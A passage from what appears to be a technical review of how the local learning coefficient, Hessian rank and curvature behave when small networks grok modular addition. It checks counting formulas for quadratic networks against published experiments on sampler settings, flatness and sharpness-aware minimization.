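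Computing the full Hessian of the regression transformer could distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues recommend testing the rank on a model that is small enough to compute its exact spectrum but still learns in stages, and the regression transformer meets both conditions. Researchers could count the eigenvalues above any threshold at each checkpoint and see whether the counts change at step 23,000, when the model stops getting better at using later examples, or during the collapse of the normalization weights.

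## Delayed generalization in modular addition

Hoogland and colleagues had to place their stage boundaries with the LLC itself, because the transformers' behaviour had few clear turning points. Grokking is a kind of training in which behaviour marks the boundary plainly. A network fits its training examples almost perfectly early on, does badly on other examples for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) counts a case as more typical of grokking the longer the delay, the more nearly perfect the training performance and the more abrupt the improvement. The step at which test accuracy rises does not depend on the Hessian or the LLC, so it can serve as an outside check on both. (It does depend on the metric, since accuracy can jump while some other measure of performance improves steadily.)

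The usual task is addition modulo a prime number p. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 53, for example, 40 + 20 gives 7. There are 53² = 2,809 possible pairs, and researchers train the network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network can either memorize the training pairs or learn a rule that works for all possible pairs.

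### A formula for quadratic networks

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues propose that grokking is a move from a memorizing region of weight space with a higher LLC to a generalizing region with a lower one. The training loss is close to zero in both regions, so the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. They do not claim that the formula predicts when gradient descent will make the move.

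The networks have one hidden layer of K units and no biases. The input is a list of d = 2p numbers, all zero except for a 1 that marks a and a 1 that marks b. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, squares it, and multiplies the result by one outgoing weight for each of the p outputs. The loss is the squared error after subtracting each output's average over the examples.

A unit therefore has d + p weights. Doubling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four changes nothing, so one direction is flat and d + p − 1 remain. If the directions of all K units are independent, then

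λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

For p = 53 and K = 10, each unit contributes 158 directions, which makes 1,580 in total and λ = 790.

The formula sets λ to half the number of first-order directions, which are the independent ways that small weight changes can alter the network's function. It assumes that the network computes the correct function exactly, every unit is in use, the units have no special algebraic relation to one another, and K is not too large. Under these conditions, the loss is quadratic along the first-order directions and constant along the rest, so the higher-order residual is zero and the Hessian rank equals 2λ, or 1,580 in the example.

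### Where the conditions fail

For modular addition, the count is slightly too high at any width. Every input has exactly one 1 in each half, so adding a constant to a unit's weights for a and subtracting it from the weights for b leaves the weighted sum unchanged. This gives each unit a second flat direction. With 10 units, the count falls from 1,580 to 1,570 and λ from 790 to 785, so the Hessian rank would still equal 2λ.

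But a network with 10 hidden units cannot solve the task exactly. Its 53 outputs are all combinations of the same 10 hidden values, whereas the correct outputs, with their averages subtracted, follow 52 independent patterns. Any network with fewer than 52 units has errors left at its best fit, so the part of the Hessian that depends on those errors also matters. The value 790 therefore shows how the calculation works, but it is not the λ of a network that has learned modular addition.

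The Hessian rank at a perfect fit cannot exceed the number of outputs, which sets a different limit for wide networks. Cullen and colleagues use 1,024 hidden units in their main experiment, which satisfies their limit on K. But that limit allows for any input, and modular addition has only 2,809 possible inputs. At this width, the formula gives more directions than the complete addition table has outputs.

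| Count for p = 53 and K = 1,024 | Directions |
|---|---|
| Formula, K(d + p − 1) | 161,792 |
| Outputs in the complete table | 148,877 |
| Independent outputs on the training pairs (40 per cent of the table) | about 59,500 |
| Upper limit if each unit uses one frequency | 34,242 |

For the training loss, which is what the sampler uses, the formula overcounts once the network has more than about 380 units.

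The last row concerns the condition that the units have no special relation to one another. Networks that grok modular arithmetic often represent numbers as waves, because addition modulo p corresponds to a shift around a circle. A quadratic unit can combine a and b by multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b. With p = 53 there are 26 frequencies, so 1,024 units would have to share them.

Units with the same frequency have overlapping effects, so however many there are, first-order changes in their incoming weights span at most 8 × 105 = 840 directions, and changes in their outgoing weights span at most 9 × 53 = 477. The 8 is two phases of the outgoing wave times four of the incoming waves, the 105 counts the changes to the weighted sum, and the 9 counts the functions needed to write the square of two added waves. For 26 frequencies, these bounds total 26 × 1,317 = 34,242, about a fifth of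 what the formula gives.

The Hessian rank and 2λ could also differ here. When units overlap in this way, the effects of some parameter changes cancel to first order, but the changes may still raise the loss at fourth order. This increase would add to λ but not to the rank.

### Which basin has the higher coefficient?

Cullen and colleagues also give a formula for the memorizing solution. They assume that the incoming weights stay frozen at their random starting values and only the outgoing weights are trained, and find that λ is at most pK/2. For 1,024 units this is 27,136, far below the 80,896 given by their formula for the generalizing solution, (3p − 1)K/2. The memorizing solution therefore has the lower λ at every width, because p is always less than 3p − 1, which is the reverse of the order they propose.

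The two numbers are not comparable, because the memorizing formula leaves out two thirds of the weights. Cullen and colleagues allow for a generalizing solution that effectively uses fewer distinct units, in which case that smaller number replaces K. That number would have to be 343 or lower to bring λ below 27,136. They also found that the final estimated LLC grew in proportion to the width, and took this as evidence that a wide network is not just a small solution with redundant units. A solution that uses, for example, a quarter of the units at every width would be compatible with both results.

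Counting directions within the full network better supports their claim. A memorizing solution whose incoming weights are still close to random can, in general, adjust every training output independently. Its Hessian rank would be about 59,500 and its λ about 29,750. If the network then moves to a solution in which each unit uses one frequency, the rank falls to 34,242 or less, a drop of more than 40 per cent. λ may fall by a smaller proportion because of the residual. These figures assume an exact fit to the training pairs, but they suggest that the Hessian rank should drop when such a network groks.

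### The measured curves

Cullen and colleagues trained the network with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units from 100 random seeds and estimated its LLC from the training data alone. The training loss fell sharply almost at once. The estimated LLC rose to a peak before the test accuracy began to rise sharply, then declined during that rise, while the training accuracy barely changed. The estimate kept falling after both accuracies had levelled off, until it reached a plateau. Runs with other values of p, widths, learning rates and weight decays gave similar curves.

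The peak is therefore an early sign of the transition, but it is hard to say how early because the published curves are averages over seeds. If individual networks grok at different times, the averaged curve has a broader peak and a slower decline than any single run, and the delay between peak and transition in one network could differ from the delay in the averages.

The rise to the peak is weaker evidence than the fall. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, had made similar estimates at a hackathon. A reader commented that the early part of their curve did not pinpoint the start of generalization, because the falling training loss could explain why the learning coefficient rose more steeply there. A steep loss slope lowers the estimate, and the slope shrinks as the network fits its examples, which supports this objection. The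 later fall does not have this problem because it happens at nearly constant training loss.

The Hessian's trace, estimated with 100 random vectors, followed the estimated LLC closely through most of training. Both measures peaked and began to fall before the test accuracy rose, so either would have been enough to find the transition. After the network had generalized, the trace began to rise again while the LLC kept falling.

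At a minimum with a quadratic loss, the estimated LLC is half the soft eigenvalue count, so even a very steep direction adds no more than 1/2 to the estimate. If the trace rises while this count falls, as in the late separation, the curvature must be concentrating in fewer, steeper directions. Cullen and colleagues similarly interpret the separation as weight decay continuing to simplify the network while the directions still in use become sharper. A count of eigenvalues above a suitable threshold would probably fall at this stage too.

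### How far the sampler moves the estimate

Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of one trained model repeatedly, changing only the localization strength γ and the sampler's step size. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude and fell on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of γ, as expected for a spectrum without a gap. The team concluded that an exact comparison with their formula is difficult. Their finding that the final estimate grows linearly with p and K therefore tests the formula's form but not its slope.

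The main settings were nβ = 30, γ = 5, a step size of 0.0001 and three chains of 700 steps, including 100 of burn-in. The pull towards the checkpoint gives a curvature cutoff of 5/30, or about 0.17, but the chains are too short to spread much along directions with curvature well below 0.5. A direction whose curvature drops from 2 to 0.1 would add almost nothing to the estimate but still count fully towards the exact LLC and the Hessian rank. Since the trace also fell during the transition, weakening curvature could account for part of the measured drop.

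*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used the same γ for another small network that learned addition modulo 53, but set nβ to 2, which puts the cutoff at 2.5. LLCs from the two experiments would count different sets of directions, even at the same weights.

Cullen and colleagues also found that higher learning rates gave less severe grokking and a lower peak in the estimated LLC. They measured severity as the gap between training and test accuracy, averaged over training, for runs that finished with at least 95 per cent test accuracy. They suggest that large steps keep the network away from sharp memorizing solutions, but they do not derive this from the theory.

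### Predicting how long grokking takes

If the LLC describes the competing regions correctly, it might also help predict how long the delay lasts. *How to explain grokking* (2024) models a network that has memorized its data as wandering at random among weights with zero training error until it reaches the much larger region around the general solution. No loss barrier separates the two regions, so the length of the delay depends on their volumes, much as the speed of some chemical reactions depends on how rarely molecules fall into the right arrangement.

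In December 2025, Lakkapragada tested the Arrhenius-style rule on modular addition as well as on the toy model of superposition. Of 500 networks trained on 40 per cent of the addition table for p = 53, 168 grokked, and Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of each before and after. The fitted line of log transition time against the change in free energy sloped downwards but explained little of the variation.

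The sample may have distorted the slope. The 168 networks exclude any that would have needed longer than the training run to grok, so the longest delays are missing. Each run also had only 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, which limited the time resolution.

Another difficulty is that the sampler settings can alter the relative positions of the points as well as the scale of the plot. With about 1,120 training pairs, the free energy is roughly 1,120 times the loss plus 7 times λ. When the training loss is near zero both before and after, nearly all of the change comes from λ. If the settings make the estimate of λ ten times too small, the change in the λ term shrinks tenfold, but any change in loss stays the same. The result is at most a hint that a larger change in LLC goes with a different delay, and here too nobody measured the barrier between the two regions.

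### Flat networks that never generalized

According to an old hypothesis, networks generalize better when training ends in a flat region of the loss. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) tested this by deliberately making the loss flatter with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, then uses the gradient at that point for the training step. This favours weights whose neighbours also have low loss.

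Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers on addition modulo p, for p = 97 and p = 113, using 30 per cent of the pairs. The training used weight decay, SAM, both or neither, with five seeds per setting. A run counted as having grokked when training and test accuracy both passed 99 per cent. Harwani computed the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at the final checkpoint, using 50 Lanczos steps, and averaged it over three seeds. The table shows the results for p = 113, with ranges over the values of SAM's ρ.

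| Layers | Training method | Runs that grokked, per setting | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 0 of 5 | 0.0021 |
| 1 | Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 0.0547 |
| 1 | SAM | 0 of 5 | 0.00001 to 0.0018 |
| 1 | SAM and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 0.12 to 66 |
| 2 | Neither | 0 of 5 | 7.0 |
| 2 | Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 59,100 |
| 2 | SAM | 0 of 5 | 0.00015 to 0.48 |
| 2 | SAM and weight decay | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1.5 to 275 |

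In the one-layer network, weight decay led to grokking in every run, while no run without regularization grokked. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 26 times as large with weight decay as without regularization. SAM alone made the loss flatter than in the unregularized runs at every value of ρ in the table, but none of the SAM runs grokked. Flatness, as measured by this eigenvalue, is therefore not enough for generalization.

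Reversing the rule, so that a large eigenvalue indicates grokking, works for the one-layer network but not for the two-layer one. In the two-layer network, the eigenvalue averaged 7.0 in the unregularized runs, which did not grok, and around 2 in some settings with SAM and weight decay, where every run grokked. The averages are also uncertain. For the one-layer network with weight decay, the standard deviation was 0.0553, slightly more than the mean.

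Part of the pattern may come from the networks' confidence. Harwani used the cross-entropy loss, which flattens as a network becomes more confident, much as the regret of the cheese-seeking mouse can. Without weight decay, the weights can keep growing and make the network increasingly confident in its memorized answers. Harwani raises this objection to a different flatness measure, but it also applies to the largest eigenvalue.

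SAM did speed up grokking when weight decay was already causing it. The transition came up to four times earlier, measured in passes through the data, although each SAM step needs two gradients instead of one. Harwani attributes this to SAM responding to a steep direction as if it were steeper than it is, which can make a memorizing solution unstable under SAM even though ordinary gradient descent would stay there.

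These experiments weaken the case for using the size of the largest eigenvalue as a marker. Harwani measured it only at the end of training, so the experiments do not show how it changes when grokking occurs. They also give no information about the Hessian rank, since one eigenvalue does not determine how many others are nonzero.

### Same trace, different rank

Harwani also constructed a small example to illustrate the difference between curvature and rank. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the correct output is the product of the first two entries. A memorizing ReLU network has one hidden unit for each training example, while a generalizing network needs only four, one for each combination of the first two signs. Harwani proved that the Hessian has the same trace at both solutions if their weights have the same scale.

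The construction also determines the other measures. The table gives them for 20 inputs, 1,000 training examples spread evenly over the possible inputs, and a weight scale of 1.

| Measure | Memorizing | Generalizing |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 22 | 22 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 0.022 | about 1 |
| Hessian rank | 1,000 | 76 |
| LLC (λ) | 500 | 38 |

The memorizing network can change its output on each example separately, so the Hessian has 1,000 equal eigenvalues. In the generalizing network, about 250 examples share each unit, and only 19 independent changes per unit affect the training outputs. The same total curvature is spread over 76 directions instead of 1,000, which makes each of them steeper. No unit is close to the kink in ReLU at either solution, and the residual is zero, so the rank is exactly 2λ. (Adding idle units to make the two networks equally large would not change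 any row, provided that those units stay off on all the training examples.)

A generalizing solution can thus have a larger top eigenvalue but a much lower rank than a memorizing one. Harwani's transformers might not behave this way, but their larger eigenvalues after grokking are compatible with a fall in rank.

### Other measurements during grokking

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) tracks the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue in networks that learn two or three tasks at once. This eigenvalue reached about −63 for the loss on all tasks together with a weight decay of 1.0, and about −17 with 0.1. By the time the first task generalized, the smallest eigenvalue for that task's own loss had moved back towards zero, but the other task's had not yet done so. Negative eigenvalues also appeared in networks without weight decay, which never grokked. Wherever the smallest eigenvalue is clearly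 negative, the network is not at a minimum and the exact LLC is not defined.

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses a measure closer to a count, the sharpness dimension, which depends on the whole Hessian spectrum. It weighs the directions in which a training step shrinks small disturbances against those in which it magnifies them, and it captured the suddenness of grokking better than the other measures compared. However, the thresholds between the two kinds of direction are eigenvalues of zero and 2 divided by the learning rate, so an eigenvalue that crosses the upper threshold can change the sharpness dimension without changing the Hessian rank.

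*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) measures the rank of a weight matrix, not of the Hessian. With the first layer written as a product of two matrices, the effective rank of that product peaked at the onset of grokking and then fell. Lower-rank weight matrices lower the Hessian rank in linear networks, but not necessarily in nonlinear ones. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) conjectures that the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues after grokking helps determine the delay, but leaves the measurement to future work.

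The missing experiment is feasible because a quadratic network with p = 53 and 100 hidden units has 15,900 weights, so its full Hessian takes about 2 gigabytes in 64-bit arithmetic. Researchers could compute every eigenvalue at a series of checkpoints and compare the counts at several thresholds with the rise in test accuracy. Squared error would suit this test better than cross-entropy, because under cross-entropy the network's growing confidence can by itself push eigenvalues below the thresholds.
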